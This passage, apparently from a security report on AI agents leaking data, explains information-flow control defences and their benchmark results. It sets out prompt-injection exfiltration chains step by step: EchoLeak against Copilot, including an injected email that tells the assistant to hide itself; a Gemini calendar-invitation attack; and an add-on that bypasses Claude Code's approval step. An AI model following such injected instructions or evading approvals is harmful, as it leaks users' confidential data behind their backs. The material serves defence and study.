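None of the queries names the firm, so a filter that examined them one at a time would probably let them all through. The search company can connect them because they come from the same account within a few minutes. The operator of any website the agent opens can also see which page was requested and when.

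Whether this matters depends on who can see the queries. An attacker who plants an instruction usually can't read a search company's records, so they would gain more by getting the agent to open a page on their own server. When there is no attacker, the risk depends on how long the search company keeps the queries, who works there, and who else can obtain them.

An agent can avoid much of this leakage by doing its web research before it opens any private files, because its queries can then contain only what the user typed. But this order prevents it from looking up anything it finds in the files. Ana could instead approve every query, though she would soon stop reading them carefully if the agent ran dozens. Searching a downloaded copy of public sources keeps the queries inside the company, but the answers may be out of date.

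### EchoLeak, from an email to an outside server

The best-documented attack of this kind is EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, found it. In Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, the case appears as a chain of steps, each of which got past a particular safeguard. It can also be read as a series of decisions to trust something:

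1. The mailbox accepted an email from a stranger. The attacker needed no account at the company and had no way to question Copilot directly.
2. The search treated the email as part of the company's knowledge. Willison notes that the email covered several common office subjects, so that ordinary questions were likely to retrieve it.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. The stranger's text was in the same context as the company's own documents, and it told the model to pick out the most sensitive information there.
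4. The application accepted the model's answer, which now included an image address containing that information.
5. The program that displayed the answer tried to load the image without asking the user.
6. A Microsoft service that the program was allowed to contact passed the request on to the attacker's server, and the information went with it.

Microsoft had placed filters at several points along this path, and the attack got past all of them.

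As with ConfusedPilot, access checks gave no protection because Copilot used only the employee's own rights. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot can draw on a user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. A rule that compared the content's permitted readers with its destination would have stopped the last step.

Reports describe EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. Afterwards, the employee would have seen no sign of the attack except perhaps a broken image. The email could also instruct Copilot not to mention it, so the sources listed under the answer would not have revealed the attack. To find it, an investigator would have needed a record of Copilot's context.

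Aim Labs built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing the flaw that spring and finished in May. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025, rated critical and listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers would have had trouble noticing such an attack, but Microsoft was better placed to look for one because the requests went through one of its own services.

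EchoLeak was demonstrated against a real product and had no known victims. Reddy and Gujral still call it the first known case of prompt injection used for concrete data theft in a product in everyday use, and say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison writes that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. EchoLeak seems to have been new because it worked without the user clicking anything, on an assistant that thousands of businesses had connected to their internal files.

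Aim Labs also coined the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text makes a model use other data in its context. Willison sees no need for the term because he thinks the attack has the same cause as every other prompt injection.

Reddy and Gujral recommend never placing external emails directly beside internal documents and the user's question. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Such a restriction removes one of Willison's conditions, but it also removes useful material, such as the supplier's genuine emails when Ana's assistant is working on the supplier's payment terms.

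### A calendar as the way out

An attacker does not always need an outside server. In January 2026, The Hacker News described a flaw that the security company Miggo had found in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When the victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini reads the description along with the other events.

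In the demonstration, Gemini then summarised the victim's private meetings for a day, created a new event with the summary in its description, and gave the victim a harmless reply. According to Miggo, many companies configure their calendars so that the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

A check on outside web addresses would not have caught this, because the data stayed in Google Calendar and reached the wrong recipient through an ordinary sharing setting. The attack also required Gemini to be able to create events, whereas EchoLeak only required Copilot to write an answer. Asking the user to confirm each new event would have given the victim a chance to notice the attack, but it would also slow down everyone who uses the assistant to arrange meetings. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, and The Hacker News mentions no real attack that used it.

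Other demonstrations from the same weeks used different entry points. Varonis, a data security company, showed that a single click could let an attacker extract sensitive data from Microsoft's Copilot, in an attack it named Reprompt. Other researchers showed that a malicious add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could bypass human approval of the agent's actions and send out the user's files. An approval step therefore protects data only if nothing the agent loads can bypass it.

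### Leaks without an attacker

If Ana's assistant tells the supplier about the 11% margin to explain why the company can't pay sooner, a detector for injected instructions will find nothing, because the only instruction came from Ana.

Software faults can also send retrieved content to the wrong recipient. Early in 2026, Microsoft's Copilot reportedly summarised emails that carried a confidentiality label. A company may use such labels to keep certain emails out of AI systems, and in that case the system itself is the wrong recipient, even if it shows the summary only to people allowed to read the email. The summary may also have lost the original's label.

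Agents can also leave material where anyone can find it. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 30 September 2026) reported that AI agents had exposed sensitive company data in screenshots, a problem known as PixelLeak. Screenshots are hard to check because software that searches text for confidential names or numbers will miss them in an image unless it first extracts the text. Screenshots also tend to show more than the task required, such as a second open window.

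Sometimes the wrong recipient is the company that makes the tool. In July 2026, Willison wrote that Grok Build, a programming agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, had uploaded users' data to xAI. He had seen no official explanation why. The company replied that it had kept data by default during an early test phase, except for customers with a no-retention arrangement, and that it had respected users' choice to turn uploading off. It then disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything uploaded until then.

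The company also published the program's code, so outsiders can now inspect what the program sends, but they can't check whether the company has deleted the earlier uploads. These users' data did reach a recipient that many of them may not have expected. No one has shown that this happened through EchoLeak or the Gemini flaw. Willison's account does not establish that anyone misused the data.

### The companies that run the model

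Unless Ana's company runs the language model itself, another company receives C as soon as the assistant puts it in the context, even if the answer never mentions the memo. Often several companies receive it. An application may send its requests to a router, a service that forwards each one to a host, perhaps the cheapest available. That host may be a reseller that passes the request on to another company.

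In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts after they are sent. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing a canary token, which is bait such as a unique web address or fake login details. No legitimate system would use these tokens, and each appeared in only one prompt, so any use of one showed that someone or something had obtained it from that prompt.

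The team found signs that intruders had broken into at least three hosting companies. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the most serious case involved about 200 stolen keys to Amazon cloud accounts. The thieves tried some of them within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests.

Other prompts reached the wrong people without a break-in. Several resellers could use ordinary logging functions to read and keep customers' prompts. Some hosts based in the United States passed prompts on to AI organisations in China, and one of the planted links appeared in the internal chat of a company there. Techno-Science describes a link that somebody in China opened 24 days after the team sent it, and that was later opened on several other devices.

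A setting called zero data retention is supposed to stop hosts from storing prompts and answers. The team sent planted links with this setting on and found them in use days later. Moore's explanation, quoted by Cybernews, is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The company that receives the request may honour the setting, but the next company in the chain may not have agreed to it.

A login with a stolen key is hard to explain innocently. An opened link is weaker evidence of theft, because security software may open every link it finds. But if a link from a zero-retention prompt is opened days later, somebody must have stored at least the link. The method misses anyone who reads a prompt without touching the bait, so the number of leaks it finds is a minimum.

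The study does not show how common such leaks are across the industry or, as Techno-Science points out, that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. Two million prompts and a few hundred stolen keys are also not enough to calculate a risk per prompt, because the thieves may have copied many more prompts than they used.

According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, the router OpenRouter responded to the study by removing three hosts, which neither it nor Dragos named. It also suspended the zero-retention status of 125 endpoints (the connections through which it offers models) until they pass a check, in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the intruders had not broken into its own systems.

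These thefts are the only attacks in this account carried out by real intruders rather than researchers. Dragos can prove only that they took bait. But the hosts processed the bait alongside real customers' requests, and Cybernews and Network Security Magazine both report that the intruders almost certainly copied those requests too. When a company uses retrieval, its requests contain passages from its documents. An intruder at a host could therefore collect contracts and memos from many companies without breaking into any of their document stores.

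A company can reduce this risk by choosing its hosts instead of accepting a router's default, and by planting its own bait to test whether privacy settings have any effect. It can also use software that removes passwords and keys from prompts before they are sent. This software recognises passwords and keys by their format, so it would miss C, because a margin of 11% looks like any other percentage. Running the model on the company's own machines keeps C away from every host, but Moore warns that this is expensive. It also would not stop the assistant from putting the 11% in a search query or an email.

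## What rule decides whether content may go to a destination?

Access checks can't stop Ana's assistant from copying the 11% margin in C, the internal memo, into an email to the supplier. To prevent this, software has to track the content from the memo to the email. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data, carrying them through every copy and combination, and checking them before the data reaches a destination. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted or who could have written it.

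### Military secrets and the first flow rules

Suppose an officer may read secret files and edit a public notice. A program running with the officer's rights could copy a secret paragraph into the notice, and an access check would approve both steps. In the 1970s, Bell and LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, addressed this problem in a series of reports for the US Air Force. In their model, nobody may read a file above their own security level, and a program that reads at one level may not write at a lower one. They called the restriction on writing the star property.

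Bell (1974) simplified the check in *Secure Computer Systems*. The system records one current level for each program instead of comparing every open file with every other. The program may read files at or below that level, append to files at or above it, and rewrite only files at exactly that level. An assistant's context can likewise have a single label.

Security levels are too coarse for an office, where one file is for the sales team and another for the lawyers. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) replaces them with classes of any kind. For example, if a database holds medical, financial and criminal records, a report combining medical and financial data could go only into files approved for both. The model also separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on.

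For such a scheme to be consistent, information that may flow from a memo to a draft and from the draft to an email must also be allowed to flow straight from the memo to the email. Otherwise somebody could get around a ban on the direct flow by adding a step. Any two classes must also have a least restrictive class that can receive information from both. Mathematicians call this structure a lattice. It lets software check each step separately, because a series of permitted steps can't add up to a forbidden flow.

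Biba, also at MITRE, applied the idea in 1977 to integrity, where the danger is that unreliable data will contaminate something people rely on. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, so Ana's assistant could not read D, the outsider's email. He also proposed a more lenient policy, the low-water mark. In the version summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, the assistant could read D, but its integrity would fall to D's level, and so would the integrity of anything it modified afterwards.

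Confidentiality and integrity need separate labels. C is confidential and trusted, while a stranger's public web page is neither. If a single label marked C as "high" and the web page as "low", confidentiality would forbid any flow from high to low, and integrity would forbid any flow from low to high. Nothing could then flow between the two classes, as Ray (2018) points out.

### How labels combine

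Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to agents that call tools. In the more detailed version of their labels, a confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and an integrity label is the set of people who could have written it. Text derived from two sources *x* and *y* may go only to people who may read both. But anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result. So

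*readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

*writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)*

Ana, Ben and the supplier may read A, the current contract, but only Ana and Ben may read C, so a summary of both may go only to Ana and Ben. If only Ana and Ben can edit A, and the outsider wrote D, all three count as possible writers of a summary of A and D. Many systems use just two integrity values, trusted and untrusted, and mark a result as untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

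In an ordinary program, software can trace which variables a result depends on. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that its output depends on all of it. Once C is in the context, even a message containing only "payment is due within 30 days" gets C's restrictions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, calls this problem "label explosion". After an agent has read enough files, every output has the restrictions of every file, so the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

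Measuring which inputs influenced a response could reduce the problem. Costa and colleagues mention a method that does this, then has the model write a new response from those inputs alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the model never received C while writing it.

### Two rules for Ana's message

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls permitted flow and trusted action.

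**Permitted flow** compares the recipients with the content's label. The assistant may send something only if

*recipients ⊆ readers(content)*

The **trusted action** rule allows the assistant to take a consequential step, such as sending an email or deleting a file, only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to take it.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the supplier the current payment terms. Her request counts as trusted. If the assistant opens only A, the message passes both rules, because the supplier may read A and nothing untrusted is in the context. If it also opens C, only Ana and Ben may read everything in the context, so permitted flow blocks the message. Now suppose the outsider had sent D to Ana, Ben and the supplier, and the assistant opens A and D but not C. Permitted flow allows the message because the supplier may read everything in the context, but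 trusted action blocks it because the outsider's text may have influenced the decision to send it.

A builder still has to decide whether an email must pass both rules or only one. Costa and colleagues note that requiring both gives strong guarantees. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool that sends data run if it passes either rule.

| Documents in the context | Allowed readers | Decision | If both rules must hold | If one is enough |
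|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana, Ben, supplier | trusted | sent | sent |
| A and C | Ana, Ben | trusted | blocked | sent |
| A and D | Ana, Ben, supplier | untrusted | blocked | sent |
| A, C and D | Ana, Ben | untrusted | blocked | blocked |

The lenient version blocks only the last row, where an outsider's text and a restricted memo are both in the context and the recipient isn't allowed to read the memo. Those are the conditions an attacker needs to steal data. This version lets Ana deliberately share a restricted figure without further approval, but it also lets the assistant disclose the margin by mistake and pass on D's false terms.

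### What the rules miss

The rule guarantees only that no data reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it. The rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection. An instruction in D could still make the assistant give the supplier false terms or delete a contract.

Trusted action alone doesn't stop accidental leaks. The assistant might add the 11% margin to the message even when its context contains no untrusted text. Costa and colleagues argue that disclosures made in a trusted context can be assumed intentional. That assumption is reasonable if Ana asked the assistant to send the figure, but here she asked only for the payment terms. Costa and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted.

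Requiring both rules leaves other gaps. For example, B, last year's contract, would pass both if the supplier is allowed to read it, because neither rule checks whether its terms are still in force.

The rules also work only at the exits where software applies them. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user and calls to the language model as harmless, so their software checks only tool calls, though they note that a builder can add earlier checks. But in EchoLeak, the data left when a program displayed the answer. And when an outside company hosts the model, that company receives C before any tool call.

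A program's decisions can also reveal information. Denning gives the example of a program that sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. If *b* was not zero at the start, anyone who sees *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was zero, even if the program left *b* unchanged. She calls this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, in which a program copies the data or something calculated from it.

An assistant could leak part of C in the same way. Suppose it offers the supplier early payment only if the margin is above 10%. Even if the offer contains no text from C, a supplier who knows the policy learns something about the margin whether or not the offer arrives. Costa and colleagues guarantee protection only against explicit flows. They write that a system that also stopped implicit flows would essentially have to forbid any action with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something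 confidential.

Even a refusal can leak information. Denning warns that a program could deliberately attempt forbidden operations in a pattern that encodes a secret, which the program's owner could then read from the record of aborted operations. An assistant that answers ordinary questions at once but goes silent after consulting C has a similar weakness.

### Declassification and endorsement

Suppose Ana works out from the margins in C that the company can pay the supplier ten days sooner, and she wants to offer this. The offer depends on C, so the permitted-flow rule blocks it. Sending it would require declassification, a deliberate decision to let data reach readers whom its label excludes. The corresponding decision for integrity is endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted for a stated use. For example, Ana might phone the supplier to confirm that a message about new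 terms is genuine, then endorse it so that the assistant can update her payment schedule.

Such exceptions have existed for as long as the rules. Bell exempted some programs from the star property, but only if someone had shown that they would not cause the leaks the property was meant to prevent. McLean (1987) discusses a principle that forbids changing the level of any object in use, and concludes that a model that allowed no exceptions to this principle would be too restrictive.

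Endorsement can replace many separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with ten tasks, each requiring a trusted action. A user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls, but the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any hidden text.

Kolluri and colleagues leave declassification out of their system. Whether to release private data often depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each message. Ana might be willing to tell the supplier that the company can pay sooner, but changing C's label to allow this would also let the assistant send the margins.

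An attacker must not be able to trigger the exception. If D could persuade the assistant to declassify C, the label would offer no protection. Researchers call a release robust if untrusted data can't influence the decision to release. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, proof of where data came from must not automatically make the data trusted.

Costa and colleagues also propose limiting how much information an exception lets through. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted text and may answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, too little to carry an injected instruction. But one bit may still do harm if the question is whether the payment terms have changed and the model bases its answer on D. Repeated releases of confidential data also add up. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a margin between 0% and 100% to the nearest whole percent.

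### Purpose, roles and the terms of disclosure

Even an accurate list of readers may be the wrong test. Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that adequate privacy protection depends on the norms of specific contexts. A context here is a social setting, such as medicine or banking, not the text given to a model. Some norms concern what information is appropriate in a setting. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a patient can appropriately discuss a physical condition with a doctor, but not their salary. Other norms concern how the information may be passed on afterwards.

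An essay in the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica lists roles and principles of transmission among the theory's key elements. A role is the capacity in which somebody sends or receives information, such as doctor or employer. A principle of transmission is a condition on the flow of information, such as confidentiality when a patient tells a doctor something.

Suppose an employee gives the personnel department a doctor's note to arrange sick leave. The note's label might list everyone in that department as a permitted reader. If the same people later use the note to decide on a promotion, permitted flow allows this because no new reader has seen it, even though the employee disclosed it for another purpose. The rule can also be too strict. If the employee collapses at work, a paramedic may need to know what the note says, but the label doesn't list any paramedics.

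Richer labels could answer part of this objection. Denning's classes can represent kinds of information, and she notes that a system can protect the link between names and salaries separately from the list of names or the list of salaries. A label could also record a purpose, such as sick leave. Someone would then have to define each purpose and decide which one each new action serves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express.

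Asking people for consent each time doesn't remove the difficulty. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) objects that consent assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She calls instead for norms on what websites may collect, who they may share it with and under what conditions. She is writing about website privacy policies, but Ana would face a similar problem if her assistant asked her to approve a release halfway through a long task.

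### How well do models judge such norms?

A language model can take purpose and roles into account, so some builders have the model decide what to disclose. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests of this approach. PrivacyLens showed a gap between what models say about privacy norms and what they do when using tools. Instructions to protect privacy reduced improper disclosures but did not eliminate them, even in frontier models. AgentDAM tests whether agents on websites use only the personal data a task requires, and CIMemories tests how agents reuse saved memories in different situations. According to Shim and colleagues, this research shows that agents disclose too much even during routine tasks.

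Their own experiments add an attacker. In one scenario, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants to obtain it. The agent has strict instructions to check who is asking and to get the man's consent before sharing anything. An earlier project, SPR, developed these instructions through repeated simulated attacks. With the instructions in place, the attacks SPR found obtained only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items.

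Shim and colleagues then tried three new attacks, none of which used prompt injection. One presents the disclosure as a contribution to shared work. Another asks the agent to correct a set of records, which reveals the true entries because the agent leaves them unchanged. The third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. These attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items.

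The instructions required consent whenever somebody requested information, but the model had to recognise the request. An agent can therefore have the right rule in its instructions and still fail to apply it. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent in simulated applications, and another model judged the leaks, so the percentages may not carry over to other products.

The researchers also tested a check that runs outside the agent's conversation whenever the agent writes or shares something. With this check, leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3%, though the comparison somewhat favours it because the new attacks were aimed at the earlier type of defence. The check still relies partly on a model. When the recipient isn't already approved or banned, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records to determine whether it reveals anything from them. The person whose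 data is at stake decides whether to authorise the release, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the disclosure is proper.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

The main argument for fixed rules is that an attacker can't persuade software to skip a comparison of two lists. A model used as a guard reads text that the attacker may have written, and nobody can specify exactly what it will allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can inspect explicit rules, test them against a specification and tighten them without accidentally permitting something the rules previously blocked. Software can check some rules before an agent's code runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this by expressing the rules as types, which describe what data and actions a program may use.

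The case for using a model's judgement is that no one can list every proper disclosure in advance. A fixed rule also depends on correct labels. If somebody mistakenly marks C, an internal memo on margins, as readable by the supplier, permitted flow will approve the leak every time, whereas a model might detect that the memo doesn't belong in a message about payment terms.

These arguments favour combining a fixed rule with a model. The rule can set the outer limit, and the model can withhold something the rule would allow, such as the doctor's note when a manager is considering a promotion. The model should not be able to release what the rule forbids. An attacker who manipulates the model can then remove its added restrictions but not the rule's limit. The model can still block useful work by withholding too much, and exceptions such as the paramedic's need someone who has the authority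 to approve them and can be reached in time.

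## How well do systems enforce such rules, and at what cost?

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read the morning's email and then send the supplier the payment terms from A, the current contract. One of the emails is D, from the outsider. Once D is in the context, the trusted-action rule blocks the message to the supplier, even if its payment terms come directly from the contract.

D stays in the context, so it restricts the rest of the conversation, as would C, the memo on margins. Ana could start a new conversation for every task, but then she would have to carry results between them herself. Most systems that enforce flow rules therefore keep restricted text away from the model that decides what to do.

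### Working with text the planner can't see

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. A planner model chooses the tools but doesn't read untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Software stores each tool result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name to have the software send the result to someone, without reading the result itself.

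How far this goes depends on the task. Costa and colleagues give three examples:

- **Forward the three latest emails to a colleague.** The planner needs only the variable's name.
- **Summarise the emails and send the summary.** The quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable, which the planner passes on.
- **Create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting.** The planner has to learn something about the emails before it can choose the next step.

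A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the documents contain. Forwarding and summarising are data-independent, but the calendar task is not, so a planner that sees only variable names would have to guess which tool calls to make.

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, hides less from the planner than the original pattern does. It compares the label of each part of a tool result with the label of the context, and hides only the parts that would make the context more restricted. For example, the planner may see an email's date while the subject and body stay in variables. The planner can also open a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

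For the calendar task, FIDES can use the yes-or-no answers described earlier. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting. If so, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The label records the reply's type as well as its source, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject free text. A choice among *n* fixed options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options.

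An attacker can still fool the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues note that instructions in an email could make it write an empty summary, which the planner would then send to the right person.

### Fixing the plan before any tool runs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) has the planner write a program from the user's request alone. A quarantined model interprets retrieved text while the program runs but can't change the program. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL attaches "capabilities" to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy. An email policy might require that the address come from Ana's request and that the recipient be allowed to read the text. Such policies can express more than a comparison of labels can, but somebody has to write each one correctly.

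SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, also fixes the plan in advance, in a deliberately small language with six kinds of step. A plan can fetch a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat steps. Because the language is limited, software can follow the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. If a tool call would break a rule, the software rejects the plan and doesn't let the planner try again, since repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check.

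SPA also labels decisions. If a plan sends an email only when a figure in C is above 10%, the email step takes on C's label, even if the email contains nothing from C.

The same labels protect results saved for later. In one of Girrens and Wang's examples, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. An agent following a sensible plan would pay the attacker. SPA stores the invoice's label with it and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of what was saved. When the plan fetches the account number, the untrusted label comes with it, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects the number.

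SPA is less flexible than an ordinary agent because it has to follow the plan it started with. If a search returns nothing useful, SPA can't try different words.

### Keeping only the labels of influential passages

The method mentioned earlier, in which the model regenerates its response from only the inputs that influenced it, comes from Siddiqui and colleagues. Costa and colleagues describe it as looking for a subset of the context that produces a response about as useful as the full context would. If A alone is enough to produce the payment terms, the message doesn't have to inherit the restrictions on C or D.

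The new response can still leak a little about C, because the choice of subset depended on the full context. The method also has to run the model more than once, and it can't help when the task needs the restricted passage.

### What happened on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested several of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated environments for office work, travel, banking and the workplace messaging service Slack. It contains 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill. To simulate an attack, the benchmark hides instructions in content that the agent will read during the task. It then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

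Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against attacks in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and asks for specific calls. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks, FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, and FIDES with the checks carried out none. The 21 succeeded because, without the checks, nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

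AgentDojo's software counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected all three after checking the records by hand. Across the systems they tested, they dismissed such cases for one of three reasons: the benchmark counted an action that the policy had blocked, the policy allowed the action (such as sending a Slack message without a web address), or the attack changed the text of a message but not the agent's sequence of actions. Only the first is clearly a scoring error. The final count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though attacks may still have influenced the agent in ways the policies allowed.

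The next table shows the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent halved the average share of tasks it completed. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text in variables, recovered about 8 percentage points, though hiding the text made travel tasks harder. The checks alone did not reduce the ordinary agent's completion rate on travel tasks, because many travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES still had to work with variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed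 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points.

Better models can't prevent all the task failures the policy causes. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the channel. Because the list was untrusted, the policy restricted everything the agent did next.

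Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small 2026 model, gpt-5.4-nano. With the plan fixed in advance but no flow rules, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded (0.4%), all on the same banking task. Adding the flow rules reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The label check rejected about 53% of plans, typically because they passed text from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input.

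The flow rules stopped only four attacks and lowered task completion by 24 points, but this test may understate their benefit. The attack mostly tries to make the agent follow new instructions, which a fixed plan resists even without the rules. It is a weak test of cases where a correct plan uses an attacker's bank account number, which is where the rules should matter most. None of the configurations was an ordinary agent using the same model, so the results also don't show how much planning in advance hurts performance.

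Much of the difference between FIDES and SPA comes from what they check. The policies tested with FIDES mostly check whether untrusted text could have influenced the choice of action, and they let a trusted action carry untrusted content. SPA applies the integrity rule to everything a tool receives. This stricter rule covers the false account number but also blocks many ordinary tasks, such as replying to an email with details from that email. The tests used different models, so the difference between the two systems' completion rates doesn't measure how much this rule reduces task completion.

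Girrens and Wang also split the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, so that later requests depended on earlier results. Flow rules reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2%, although they acknowledge that the attack barely tests memory. When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, SPA with flow rules retrieved it 89.9% of the time, so planners can often find a saved result without seeing its contents.

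### Counting the approvals

The 84.3% for the ordinary agent in the table assumes either that nobody checks its actions or that somebody approves them all. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison unfair. Products commonly ask the user before a consequential action. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the programming tool Visual Studio Code can read files by itself but asks before making other tool calls. Flow rules can show that some of those questions are unnecessary, so a fair test should count how often each agent has to ask. The researchers use two measures. One is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks. The other is

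*TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals each) / (all tasks)*

Earlier studies compared agents with flow rules at *k* = 0, where any action that needs approval fails, with ordinary agents that had no limit on *k*.

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, is designed to avoid asking the user for approval. It gives the planner the label of the planner's context and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list its next actions. It can then either accept the resulting restrictions or ask the user to endorse the variable's text.

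With the reasoning model o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary with flow rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

So an agent that asks for approval only when a rule requires it can do more by itself than one that asks every time. PRUDENTIA's largest gain over FIDES was with another model, o4-mini, where approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, the two systems needed almost the same number of approvals.

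The argument is sound for products that ask before every consequential action, but weaker for those that use a model to decide when to ask, because they may already ask less often, though less reliably. The experiment also had no real users, so the researchers assumed that a person would approve every action in a successful run and stop every attack. They counted endorsing a long email as one approval, the same as confirming a calendar entry, although checking the email properly takes more work.

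Users also make mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many security questions start agreeing without reading them. Asking fewer questions should help. An attacker can't suppress a question that a fixed rule triggers, but might influence the text the user sees in it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of confirmation screens to future work.

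PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the conditions were ideal for hiding text from the agent, because the user tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post and never required reading what other people had written.

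### Leaks through ordinary requests

The attacks in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* obtain private data through ordinary requests, such as helping with a shared page or correcting some records. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal as an outside check against these attacks. Its software lists sensitive records with their owners and permitted readers, and tracks which records the agent has read. A separate model checks anything meant for a recipient who is neither approved nor banned.

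The shared-page attack obtained 52.2% of the sensitive items against the earlier defence, which relies on instructions to the agent, and 0.5% against FlowSeal. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% completed with the best competing defence.

Shim and colleagues prove that under FlowSeal, protected content can't reach an unapproved recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. When they replaced that model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, leaks stayed at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless requests. When they let everything through to unknown recipients, the agent completed 79.4% of the requests but leaked 24.9% of the items. FlowSeal therefore depends on a model's judgement to limit leaks while still completing harmless requests, though an attacker can't address that model as directly as the agent.

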